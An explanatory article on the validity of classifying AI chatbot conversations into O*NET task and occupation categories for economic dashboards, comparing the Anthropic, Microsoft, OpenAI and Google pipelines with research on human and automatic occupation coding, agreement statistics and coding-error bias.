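# How valid is classifying AI conversations into task categories for economic and safety monitoring?

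## How a conversation becomes a number on a dashboard

Several AI companies publish statistics on what people do with their chatbots. No company can have its staff read millions of private conversations, so a language model sorts a sample of them into categories. Most of these categories come from a US government database of jobs and their tasks. The company then publishes the percentage of conversations in each category. Economists and policymakers use these percentages as evidence of which occupations AI is reaching, and AI companies use the same kind of sorting to look for misuse.

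In an early example from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) put Computer and Mathematical occupations at 37.2% of all queries to Claude's consumer chatbot. These occupations make up about 4% of American jobs, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), so the figure looks like strong evidence that AI has reached computing work first.

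The 37.2% figure is the share of conversations from one week in December 2024 that a version of Claude matched to a task listed under a computing occupation in the government database. An earlier check had already removed conversations with no apparent connection to any occupation. The figure does not measure how many of Claude's users write software for a living, since nobody asked them what they do, or how much computing work people now do with AI. Handa and colleagues warn that a match does not make the user a professional. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own dinners.

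A *dashboard* is a regularly published set of such statistics. The *classifier* is the program that sorts the conversations or messages, usually a language model with written instructions. A *label* is the category it assigns to one conversation or message, and a label's *share* is the percentage of conversations or messages that receive it.

### O*NET and the occupational codes

Most of the labels come from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes about 1,000 occupations at four levels of detail. The most detailed level has about 19,000 *task statements*, each a sentence or so about something that people in a particular occupation do. O*NET links these to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which are worded to fit many occupations, such as "Troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems". It groups those into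 332 *intermediate work activities* (IWAs), and the IWAs into 41 generalized work activities, such as "Getting Information". The counts for each level come from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

The layer a research team chooses affects what its shares can show. Each task statement belongs to an occupation, so a team can easily convert counts of task labels into counts by occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues preferred activities, which span occupations, because they wanted to know what AI can help with wherever an activity occurs. They chose IWAs as specific enough to be informative and general enough to cover many jobs. A team that uses activities needs extra weights to say anything about a particular occupation.

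Task statements are awkward for a classifier because many nearly duplicate each other and many bundle several actions together. Handa and colleagues give the example of one statement about diagnosing and resolving network problems and another about initial debugging from logs and configuration files, which they call "functionally very similar". A conversation about a crashed server could go to either. When a statement bundles several actions, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?*, it is often hard to tell which part applies. The statement about network problems, for instance, also covers replacing defective components, which a chatbot cannot do. Cai and colleagues split the statements into 15,989 single activities, such as "Select method".

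O*NET's occupations correspond to codes in the *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC), the list of occupations used in US government statistics. SOC codes with more digits are more specific. For example, 15 covers all Computer and Mathematical occupations, and 15-1252 covers software developers. O*NET splits some SOC occupations further. Because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes wages and employment by SOC code, a researcher who has labelled a conversation with an O*NET task can look up what the matching occupation pays and how many people work in it. Most other countries use the *International Standard Classification of Occupations* (ISCO) or a related national system, which works the same way with different codes.

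### Anthropic: one task per conversation

This section follows one invented conversation through the different systems. The owner of a small online shop pastes in an error message from the shop's website, gets a fix after a few attempts, and then asks for a short apology note to customers.

Before processing any conversations with Anthropic's method, Handa and colleagues arranged the O*NET task statements in a tree, because the full list was too long for the model to take in at once. They converted each statement into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (here 768) that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They grouped statements with similar embeddings into neighbourhoods of about 40, had Claude propose broader headings for each neighbourhood, merged duplicate headings, and had Claude place every statement under the heading that fit best. The finished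 tree has 12 headings at the top and 474 in the middle, all written by Claude, and 19,530 task statements from O*NET at the bottom.

The team then drew one million conversations from Free and Pro accounts, leaving out business customers, and ran them through Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses Claude to analyse conversations and gives researchers only aggregate results. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered yes or no to one question about each conversation: "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" Because the question says "possibly", many conversations that have nothing to do with anyone's job get a yes.

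For a conversation that passed, Claude picked one of the top headings, then one of the headings beneath it, and finally a task statement. On average, it had 12 options at the first step, about 40 at the second and about 41 at the third, whereas a flat list would have had 19,530. But a wrong choice at the top can't be corrected later, because the right task statement is no longer among the options. Claude also had to return one of the options exactly as written, and the instructions mention no way to answer "none of these". A conversation about something that O*NET doesn't cover would therefore tend to be assigned to the nearest thing it does cover.

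If several options fitted, Claude had to "choose the single-most pertinent one". The shop owner's conversation would probably count as debugging, and the note to customers would not be counted in the statistics. Claude also had to identify the task *the assistant* had performed, so the label describes Claude's part (repairing code) and not the owner's purpose (getting the shop selling again).

In the last steps, Handa and colleagues dropped every task statement with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five separate accounts, to protect privacy and reduce noise. Fewer than a fifth of O*NET's task statements appear in the results. When a task belonged to several occupations, they divided its conversations equally among them. They then added up the conversations for the occupations in each SOC group to get figures like the 37.2%.

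### Microsoft: 664 decisions per conversation

Anthropic's label combines the *user's goal* and the *AI's action*, but Tomlinson and colleagues recorded the work activities in each separately for about 100,000 American conversations from January to September 2024.

In the first stage OpenAI's model GPT-4o read the whole conversation and wrote a short summary of the goal and another of the action, both in the style of an O*NET activity, with four rewordings of each. The researchers then computed embeddings of these phrasings and of all 332 IWA titles. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common:

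$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Averaging over the five phrasings keeps any single phrasing from determining an IWA's rank. This produces two rankings of the IWAs, one by closeness to the user's goal and one by closeness to the AI's action.

The rankings determine only which activities GPT-4o considers together, not which ones match. In the second stage, the model gave a yes-or-no answer on every IWA, twenty at a time, starting with the twenty closest. That takes 17 batches for the goal and another 17 for the action, or 664 decisions about one conversation. Tomlinson and colleagues chose twenty by testing different batch sizes. GPT-4o could handle that many without losing accuracy against human labels, but did worse with more. They also added the model's own summary to each batch as if it were another activity, so that the model could compare the real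 ones with it, and this brought its answers closer to people's. They describe the design as trading efficiency for thoroughness.

This pipeline typically matches a conversation to about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's, and in 40% of conversations the two sets have no activity in common. For the shop owner, the user's side might include solving a computer problem and communicating with customers, and the AI's side might include explaining technical details and writing text. The pipeline doesn't need a separate step to screen out conversations that involve no work activity, because it can leave them unmatched.

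To turn the matches into percentages, Tomlinson and colleagues split each conversation equally among its matched activities, separately for the user's side and the AI's side. If the user's goal matches three activities, each gets a third of a conversation. The resulting "activity share" includes secondary purposes that a single label would miss, but it also gives a passing remark as much weight as the main business of the conversation if both match an activity.

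### OpenAI: one message at a time

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the main study of ChatGPT. It draws on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, but its classifier labels individual messages. Some people keep everything in one long thread that jumps between topics, so a label for the whole thread would mean little. But a message is often unintelligible on its own ("now make it shorter"), so the study also gives the classifier up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context.

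The researchers ran several classifiers over the messages. One labeled each message as work-related or not. Another assigned one of 24 topics, which the researchers combined into six larger ones, and another sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing. To link the messages to occupational data, a classifier matched each message with one of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities (IWAs), and the researchers used O*NET's official grouping to map these to 41 generalized activities. The classifier did not receive the user's job or education, even where that would have helped it classify the message.

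In the shop owner's case, each message about the website would get a computing label, and the request for an apology would get a separate label. The secondary task is therefore still counted, as it is in Microsoft's system, but here its weight depends on how many messages it took. Counting messages instead of conversations can change a task's share a great deal. Suppose nine people each send one message to ask for a recipe, and a tenth sends 21 messages while debugging a program. Programming is then 10% of the conversations and 70% of the messages. Both percentages are correct, but the first is closer to a measure of how many occasions people had for using the chatbot, and the second to a measure of how much back-and-forth each use involved.

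Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 as computer programming, while Anthropic assigned 37.2% of Claude conversations to computing occupations. Some of the gap may well be real, if programmers prefer Claude, but it doesn't measure the difference between the two chatbots' users, because the percentages were calculated differently. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, including those unrelated to work, which grew from about half of the total to 73% over roughly the same period. Anthropic's is a share of conversations that had passed a check for relevance to an occupation, and its category includes system administration, data science and network troubleshooting as well as programming.

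### Who publishes the figures now

Anthropic has turned its first study into a series, the Economic Index. Its public dashboard, last updated in June 2026, covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures it calls primitives, which it obtains by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts. These cover how skilled the user seems, how complex the task is, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Anthropic (2026) published a further report in March, covering one week in February. The press reads such reports for trends. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's consumer site in three months.

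The June report changed the method again. Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of one week at a time, and a new classifier labels each conversation's main output (an explanation, an email, a piece of code) with one of more than 30 categories. Anthropic says it made the change because much of the use of Claude now consists of long sessions in which the model works by itself, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture what people do with it. A session in which Claude spends hours building an application differs greatly from the shop owner's conversation, but each must be counted as one unit in a table.

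OpenAI runs a dashboard called Signals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on October 26, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and includes downloadable monthly shares for each IWA. The data exclude company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says they probably understate business and technical use.

OpenAI's economists have also classified messages one level down in O*NET. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) matched each of more than 800,000 work messages to one detailed work activity, then compared that activity with the occupation the sender gave when signing up for a business account. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic (scheduling a meeting, for example), 21.8% as belonging to the sender's own occupation and 16.8% as belonging to someone else's. Their headline figure of 43.5% is the cross-occupation share after excluding generic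 messages (16.8 out of 38.6). The measured share of AI use that crosses occupational lines therefore depends heavily on which messages the classifier labels generic.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, analysed 14.65 million interactions with the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode and Gemini's developer interface from two weeks in April. The researchers removed personal details, used a classifier to separate work from non-work interactions, and had Gemini summarise each one. A clustering program then grouped similar summaries, Gemini described each cluster, and the classifier matched the description of each work cluster to an SOC occupation and an O*NET task. The researchers assigned non-work clusters to categories from the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend their day. They discarded any cluster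 with fewer than ten users.

Google's system thus assigns occupational labels to groups of conversations or messages, and the classifier sees only a summary of summaries for each group. This protects privacy and makes a very large sample practical. But a mistake by Gemini about a cluster's description mislabels everything in the cluster, whereas a misreading by Claude in Anthropic's original pipeline puts only one conversation in the wrong category. A large sample therefore does less to average out the errors in Google's system. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less certain for detailed occupations and activities than for broad groups.

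### Terms for judging a classifier

The reliability of these systems is easy to confuse with their validity. *Reliability* is how far repeated or independent classifications of the same item agree. *Validity* is how far a measurement captures what people say it measures. A classifier that files every question about nutrition under dietitians' work may be perfectly reliable, but the share of conversations in that category would still have poor validity as a measure of how much dietitians use AI.

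Researchers can check a classifier against human judgement in two ways. In a *blind check*, people label the items without seeing the classifier's answer. In an *acceptability check*, they see the answer and judge whether it is acceptable. The acceptability check is easier to pass. Someone who sees the shop owner's conversation labelled as debugging may well accept that label, even though they would have chosen a task about maintaining websites if they hadn't seen it.

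Suppose two people do a blind check of labels like Microsoft's. They look at the same 1,000 pairs of one conversation and one activity, and decide whether the activity matches the conversation. Each marks 50 pairs as matches, and they have 20 of those in common.

| | Rater B: match | Rater B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: match** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Rater A: no match** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
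| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 940 of the 1,000 pairs, or 94%, but almost all of the agreement is about activities that clearly have nothing to do with the conversation. Two people who each marked 50 of the pairs as matches at random would agree on 90.5% of pairs on average, because both would say "match" in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases and "no match" in 0.95 × 0.95.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement to expect by chance:

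$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula is the same for more than two categories, with $p_e$ calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products.

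Kappa depends on how common the category is. If each rater had marked 500 of the 1,000 pairs as matches and they had still agreed on 94%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88. Each conversation matches only a few of the 332 work activities, which is why Tomlinson and colleagues report overall agreement of well over 90% but a much lower kappa. Percentage agreement alone is therefore a very poor measure of how reliably raters apply such rare labels.

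If we treat rater A as the truth and rater B as the classifier, the same table becomes a *confusion matrix*, which shows how often items of each true category receive each label. *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the fraction of true matches that the classifier finds (20 of 50, or 40%). *Precision* is the fraction of the classifier's matches that are true (also 20 of 50). *Specificity* is the fraction of true non-matches that the classifier correctly leaves out (920 of 950, or about 97%). Like raw agreement, specificity is high here in large part because matches are rare.

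For a classifier that chooses among many categories, the matrix has one row and one column for each. Anthropic's 12 top headings would need 144 cells, which a modest sample could begin to fill. Its 19,530 task statements would need more than 381 million, too many for anyone ever to measure the full pattern of errors. Treating A as the truth was also a simplification. Tomlinson and colleagues say that for many conversations there is no clear right answer about which activities apply, so a disagreement may come from a mistake by the classifier, a mistake by the person, or a distinction that isn't defined in O*NET.

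## What studies of occupation coding have found

Statistical offices and survey researchers classified descriptions of work long before anyone classified chatbot conversations. They ask people what they do for a living, record the answer in the person's own words, and assign it a SOC or ISCO code. Researchers have often given the same answers to two or more coders, so there is a long record of how much trained people agree on these labels and how wrong labels affected published findings.

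### How a coder works

A typical answer consists of a job title and a few words about duties, sometimes with the employer's name and main product. Many answers are only two to four words long (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The coder compares the answer with a *coding index*, the reference work that comes with a classification. Each entry contains a code's definition, typical tasks, example job titles and similar jobs that belong under other codes. ISCO-88, the 1988 edition of the international classification, has 10 groups at the first digit, 28 at the second, 116 at the third and 390 at the fourth. If an answer is too vague for a four-digit code, the coder can stop at an earlier digit and fill the remaining places with zeros.

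Coders also follow rules for cases that the index leaves open, some of which are specific to one study. For example, if most people in a sample grow crops, the coders may agree to code the answer "farmer" as crop farmer. Even an experienced coder codes only about 2,700 jobs a month.

Coders disagree largely because the classifications depend on facts that people don't mention. Bookkeepers (3433) and accounting and bookkeeping clerks (4121) do nearly the same tasks, but ISCO-88 separates them by skill level. The difference between a chief executive and a general manager is the size of the company, which few people state. *Intercoder-reliability for coding occupations according to ISCO-88* (Maaz, Trautwein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a bank employee, who may be a cashier (4211) or a counter clerk (4212). Job titles don't help much. As Tijdens (2023) points out in *Do national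 coding indexes code the same occupations similarly*, they have vague boundaries and no fixed list, and many appear and disappear every decade.

Only the job descriptions given as examples in the index have an officially correct code. For the rest, researchers can only measure how often coders agree with each other or with a code that experts settled on.

### How often coders agree

Langezaal and colleagues report that human coders agree 42% to 71% of the time, though elsewhere in the paper they give the range as 44% to 71% and 44% to 89%. The 42% figure probably comes from Maaz and colleagues, who used the jobs of the parents of 300 German school graduates. Two professional coding institutes coded every job, without knowing that anyone else was coding the same answers. Two students, trained by the researchers and told the study's purpose, coded the same jobs. The institutes agreed on the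 first digit for 74.7% of fathers' jobs and 74.1% of mothers' jobs, and on the full four-digit code for 47.8% and 52.2%. The two students agreed with each other about as often as the institutes did, while the institute-student pairs with the lowest agreement matched on about 42% of four-digit codes.

Kappa is nearly the same as raw agreement (0.47 for the fathers, where raw agreement was 47.8%) because two people choosing among 390 codes would seldom pick the same one by chance. Individual coders may also be right more often than they agree. If two coders make mistakes independently and rarely make the same one, each needs to be right only about 69% of the time for them to agree 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48).

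*How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the codes that several German agencies gave to the same answers from two surveys, and found a kappa of about 0.5 at four digits. Neither German study comes close to 71%, so the top of the range presumably comes from the other two sources that Langezaal and colleagues cite, a 2016 paper by Russ and colleagues on an automatic coder and *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug, 2016). Both concern American classifications. The range therefore spans different countries, surveys and code lists, and is not a margin of error for any one of them.

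The German agencies disagreed about which answers were impossible to code, though these were only 1.8% to 4.9% of the total. Their codes also sometimes differed systematically, which is worse for published shares than random differences. If one agency habitually puts managers whose answers are ambiguous in a higher group than another agency does, coding more answers will not close the gap between their published percentages.

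Conrad and colleagues found that coders agreed less often on longer job descriptions from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. In a follow-up experiment, this held for occupation terms that were easy to classify, but for difficult terms, agreement was slightly higher on longer descriptions. Massing and colleagues also found lower reliability for longer answers. In the German school study, the students could look up a parent's education, training and position at work, but using more of this information didn't raise their agreement. They seem to have used it mainly when the job description was unclear.

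Conrad and colleagues also listened to coders explain their decisions aloud. The coders often used informal rules based on superficial features of the description. An invented example is coding anyone whose answer contains "manager" as a manager. If all the coders in an office share a rule like this, they will agree more often, but their codes may be no closer to what people do.

Langezaal and colleagues, citing a 2012 study by Patel and colleagues, say that one coder may also give the same description different codes in different sessions. Some of the disagreement between two coders therefore comes from each coder's own inconsistency, and would remain even if they had identical training and habits.

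Agreement is higher for job advertisements. In *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2024), three experts from Polish public employment offices each coded about 3,300 advertisements, of which 98 were usable for comparing all three experts. The Polish classification extends ISCO to six digits and more than 2,500 occupations. Pairs of experts agreed on the first digit for 86% to 88% of advertisements, and on all six digits for about 67% in two of the pairings and 74% in the third. All three experts chose the same six-digit code for 59% of advertisements. With so few advertisements, each of these figures is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points.

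The experts then saw where they had disagreed and could change their codes, which raised the pairs' six-digit agreement to between 73% and 81%. The main remaining obstacle was that the advertisements left out the education or skills that the classification depends on. In another comparison, two of the experts reviewed advertisements where they had disagreed with the employment offices' codes. One decided that the office had been right about six of 29 and that both codes were correct for another four. The other accepted both codes for seven of 30. So a substantial part of the apparent error was either the expert's own mistake or a choice between two acceptable codes.

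### Automatic coders

Programs for occupation coding are usually scored by how often they choose the same code as a human coder. Langezaal and colleagues list about a dozen, with accuracies of 46% to 79% at the most detailed level. The developers measured these accuracies, which appear comparable to human agreement, on answers from the same collections as the programs' training data. On a different dataset, three widely cited programs got only 18% to 26% of four-digit codes right.

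That dataset was AsiaLymph, a study of lymphoma in East Asia with about 36,000 job descriptions. Langezaal and colleagues used it to test OPERAG, a coder that needs no training examples. It works in three steps:

1. A search program compares the job description with every entry in the ISCO-88 coding index and retrieves the 30 closest.
2. A language model, given rules like those that expert coders use, picks the five most likely and puts them in order.
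3. The same model chooses one of the five.

Because the model can produce different lists for the same job, the program runs steps 2 and 3 five times and takes the majority answer. OPERAG matched the study's final code for 42.6% of jobs. The correct code was among the 30 retrieved in 87.8% of cases and among the five finalists in 69.4%, so the model lost much of its accuracy when choosing among those five.

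The table compares these results with those for human coders, all at ISCO's own levels of detail.

| | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of experts, Polish job advertisements (Beręsewicz and colleagues) | 86–88% | 84–86% | not reported | 75–79% |
| Two institutes, German fathers' jobs (Maaz and colleagues) | 75% | 66% | 56% | 48% |
| OPERAG against final codes, AsiaLymph (Langezaal and colleagues) | 71% | 65% | 56% | 43% |
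| Three older programs, same data | 44–58% | 37–51% | 23–33% | 18–26% |

Human coding centres agreed on 51% to 56% of AsiaLymph's four-digit codes, so OPERAG came fairly close. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OPERAG, since the human coders worked from the original Chinese, while the program worked from an English translation and with codes that the study had converted from another classification. OPERAG did have an advantage over the older programs, which used only the job titles, because it also had the tasks, employer and product. Its language model was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, which matters for confidential health data. A larger model would probably do better, but no model can work out the size of a company from a description that doesn't mention it. OPERAG found the right code for only 2.3% of the jobs that the human coders had classed as directors and chief executives.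 Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders had looked up the companies.

OPERAG's mistakes were also lopsided. The code for market gardeners and crop growers (6110) covered 7.1% of the jobs, but the program assigned it correctly in only 3.9% of those cases. In 47.3% it chose the narrower code for field crop and vegetable growers (6111), though the description didn't justify that much detail. These percentages imply that about 1,200 jobs moved from the first code to the second, while only about 16 moved the other way. A table of occupations compiled from OPERAG's codes would give field crop and vegetable growers more than twice their correct share, and a larger sample would not correct this.

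Results on other material are also mixed. Beręsewicz and colleagues trained a classifier on Polish job advertisements that got about 89% of first digits right but only 61% of six-digit codes. It did one or two percentage points better when it worked from broad groups to narrow ones than when it ignored the hierarchy. Anthropic's original pipeline also worked from broad to narrow, but Claude had to choose one heading before seeing the next level. The Polish classifier multiplies the probabilities along each path, so it can still choose a narrow occupation whose broad group did not rank first.

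High accuracy figures may depend on leaving out the hard cases. Beręsewicz and colleagues report that a British program from a 2022 paper by Turrell and colleagues was 91% accurate on job advertisements, but the test covered only the 34% of advertisements that the national statistics office's own coding program could label confidently. Commercial labels can also be inaccurate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (Achananuparp, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 63% of the SOC codes that the data company Lightcast had attached to American online résumés were right. The researchers did significantly better with a language model and a few worked examples. In *Measurement error in occupational coding*, Belloni, Meschi and colleagues used a coding program on Dutch answers from a survey of older Europeans. Even the first digit of the program's code differed from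 the survey's own for 33.7% of people's last jobs and 40% of their current ones.

### When the codes are only an intermediate step

Many researchers care less about the code than about a number they look up with it, such as an occupation's social status. These numbers are much more reliable than the codes themselves. For example, a bank cashier and a bank counter clerk have similar status, so confusing them changes the status score very little. The two German institutes agreed on only about half of the four-digit codes, but their status scores had a correlation of 0.85 for fathers and 0.86 for mothers. Maaz and colleagues also found no significant difference in how the two institutes' scores correlated with the students' grades or the number of books at home. Massing and colleagues report a reliability of 0.82 to 0.90 for status scores.

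Langezaal and colleagues found the same for health hazards. They used OPERAG's codes to look up whether each job involved exposure to 12 hazards, such as dust, pesticides and solvents, and got the same answer as with the human codes in 90% to 99% of cases. But most jobs involve no exposure to a given hazard, so even a wrong code often leads to the right answer. For aromatic solvents, OPERAG's codes led to the right answer for 89.9% of all jobs, but for only 72.7% of the jobs that were exposed according to the human codes. A study of the harm these solvents do would therefore miss more than a quarter of the exposed jobs.

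### Job changes that never happened

Coding errors matter more when researchers compare two codes for the same person. Economists want to know how often people change occupation, because people who change can lose skills and wages. One method is to code a person's job in two interviews and count a move if the codes differ. If the coders work independently each time, one wrong code can make someone who stayed in the same job seem to have moved. A single wrong code between two correct ones creates two false moves, one out of the occupation and one back.

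A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose there are only two occupations, of equal size, and coders get each job right 90% of the time. The confusion matrix for one interview is Γ. For people who stay in the same job, multiplying the matrix by itself gives the chances for two interviews:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.18 \\ 0.18 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}$$

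Among workers who stayed in the same occupation, 18% appear to have changed it. If 10% of all workers really change occupation, the survey will show 24% changing, more than twice the true figure. False changes inflate the estimate most when real changes are rare, because nearly all workers have then stayed put and can be wrongly counted as changing.

Until 1994, the CPS worked this way, with a new description and code every month. Since then, interviewers have used *dependent interviewing*, in which they ask whether the person's employer or main activities have changed since the last interview. If not, the old code carries over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced this partly to make the data more consistent from month to month. But people who report a change are still coded from scratch, as is everyone after the eight-month break in the survey's schedule.

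Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Confused about Careers?*, used the 1994 change to estimate how often coders confuse each pair of occupations. With no record of anyone's true occupation, they took all the apparent moves under the old method and subtracted those of people who, under the new method, reported a change of employer or activities. This left the apparent moves of people whose jobs hadn't changed, all of which must be false. These gave them the equivalent of ΓΓ in the example above, and they took its matrix square root to recover Γ. After they corrected for the errors, the estimated share of workers who changed occupation from one year to the next fell from 45% to about 20%. Among people who changed employer, it fell from more than 60% to about 50%.

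The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first two are that coding errors depend only on a person's true occupation and that coders get each occupation right more than half the time. The third is that errors balance, so that the number of electricians coded as plumbers equals the number of plumbers coded as electricians, and miscoding doesn't change the size of any occupation. This last assumption may be reasonable for the CPS, but it clearly fails for OPERAG's crop growers.

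Economists had known about false moves for years. Kambourov and Manovskii (2008, 2009) checked their correction against a second coding of answers from the 1970s, for which coders could use each person's work history. Others have used rules of thumb, such as counting a change of occupation only if the person also changed employer. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues object that such rules remove some real moves, because people change occupation within a company. They say the rules also keep many false moves among people who take the same kind of job elsewhere.

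The errors also hid real patterns. After the correction, the difference in tasks between people's old and new occupations was more strongly related to their age, the business cycle and their wages. So miscoding made people look too mobile and made occupations seem less important to their working lives than they are.

### Do similar tasks limit the damage?

Miscoding may matter less if most of it is between similar occupations. If a coder mistakes a bookkeeper for an accounting clerk, the code is wrong but the tasks linked to it are nearly the same. A researcher who measures jobs by their O*NET tasks instead of their codes might then avoid most of the problem.

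*How bad is occupational coding error?* (Speer, 2016) found that using task measures instead of occupation codes helps "only slightly". Uncorrected data overstated mobility by about 90% with occupation codes and by 75% with task measures. The paper also found that when researchers use tasks to explain another outcome, coding errors shrink the estimated effects by 15% to 20%.

These figures are uncertain because Speer used one of the rules of thumb, counting every change of occupation by people who changed employer as real and almost every other change as false. But Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. They confirmed that coders are more likely to confuse occupations with similar tasks. How often coders confused two occupations predicted real moves over short and medium distances better than O*NET's task descriptions did. But they also found false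 moves between occupations with very different tasks.

Coding errors affect mobility studies more than the German status scores, which held up well. The status scores compare people with each other, and the true difference in status between a doctor and a cleaner is much larger than the typical error. Mobility studies compare each person with the same person a year earlier. For most people nothing has truly changed, so any change the study measures is error.

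### From job descriptions to conversations

People who ask a chatbot for help seldom say what they do for a living, so a conversation is worse evidence of the user's occupation than even a four-word survey answer. Chin and Richmond therefore had to use the occupations that users entered when they signed up.

A conversation is better evidence of the task itself than a survey answer is. A survey respondent has to summarise a whole job in a few words, and *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025) reports that the wording of the question affects how long and specific the summary is. The shop owner from the previous section doesn't have to summarise anything, because the error message and the repaired code are in the transcript. But this removes only respondents' mistakes, and Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Mathiowetz in which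 coders' mistakes were two to five times as important. A classifier still has to choose a category, as coders do, and O*NET's roughly 19,000 task statements leave far more room for disagreement than ISCO's 390 codes.

A longer transcript improves the label only if the extra text contains the fact that separates one category from another. Otherwise it may just add more categories to choose from, as when a shop owner asks for help with a website and then with an apology.

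The inflation seen in mobility figures doesn't apply directly to a dashboard, which compares different conversations in each period instead of following the same people. If the classifier keeps making the same errors and people's use doesn't change, the shares won't change either, even if they are wrong. But the same problem arises whenever researchers compare two labels. Chin and Richmond classed a message as cross-occupation when its activity belonged to a different occupation from the sender's. A mistake about either the activity or the sender's occupation can easily turn a match into a mismatch, but it can hide a real mismatch only if the wrong label happens to match the other one. Such errors would therefore tend to make AI use look more cross-occupational than it is.

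Survey organisations also have a safeguard that AI companies mostly lack. Many automatic coders attach a probability to each code, and an expert decides the doubtful cases. Langezaal and colleagues report that this still saves 20% to 56% of the work at a threshold of 95%. They warn that language models don't produce reliable probabilities unless these are calibrated with expert-coded examples. An AI company that promises not to let its staff read private conversations also can't pass the doubtful ones to an expert.

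Differences between coders showed Massing and colleagues that agencies had different habits. Using a single classifier with one set of instructions for every conversation removes those differences, and with them a way to detect bias. The classifier's own biases affect the whole sample, and running it again will mostly reproduce them. OPERAG took a majority vote over five runs and still put nearly half of the market gardeners under the same wrong code.

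## Checks of the classifiers against human judgement

Researchers can find a bias that a classifier repeats on every run only by comparing its labels with something else, usually the judgements of people who read the same conversations. These checks are small because privacy limits how many people may read users' conversations. The people who do read them are often the researchers who built the classifier. Most published checks cover fewer than 200 items, although the category shares they support are calculated from hundreds of thousands or millions of conversations.

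### Accepting a label or choosing one

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations that users of Claude's consumer chatbot had submitted as feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy allows its researchers to read. They judged whether the label given to each conversation was acceptable at every level of the task tree. They accepted 95.3% of the labels at the top level (143 of 150), 91.3% in the middle (137) and 86% at the bottom (129), where the labels are O*NET task statements. They also checked 150 labels for how the user worked with Claude, such as delegating a whole task or trying to learn something. They applied a stricter standard to these and judged that Claude had picked the best of five labels in 90.7% of cases.

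With only 150 conversations, the luck of the draw could easily have moved the 86% by several points. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

$$0.86 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{150}} \approx 0.86 \pm 0.056$$

The interval runs from about 80% to 92%. It doesn't account for lenient reviewers or for differences between feedback and ordinary traffic. The uncertainty is much larger for any single category. A category with 5% of the conversations would contribute only seven or eight to the sample. If it contributed seven and the reviewers accepted them all, its true error rate could still be as high as 35%.

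The check also did not test the screening step, because a conversation that Claude wrongly screened out has no path through the tree for a reviewer to judge.

Reviewers who are asked whether Claude's label is acceptable tend to agree with it more often than reviewers who label the conversation without seeing Claude's choice, partly because many conversations fit several task statements. If a conversation fits three statements equally well, and Claude and a person each pick one of them at random, they will pick the same one only a third of the time, though the person would accept Claude's choice every time. A reviewer who has seen a plausible label also has little reason to search 19,530 task statements for a better one.

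Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, chose a blind check for this reason. The study classified 177,436 tools that AI agents can use, such as functions for reading a file or sending an email. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools under the same 12 top headings that Handa and colleagues had used. Stein then used the survey platform Prolific to recruit fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning, who applied the same headings without seeing Claude's answers. Six of them labelled 100 servers and the other eight 100 tools. They agreed with Claude on 78% of the servers and 74% of the tools.

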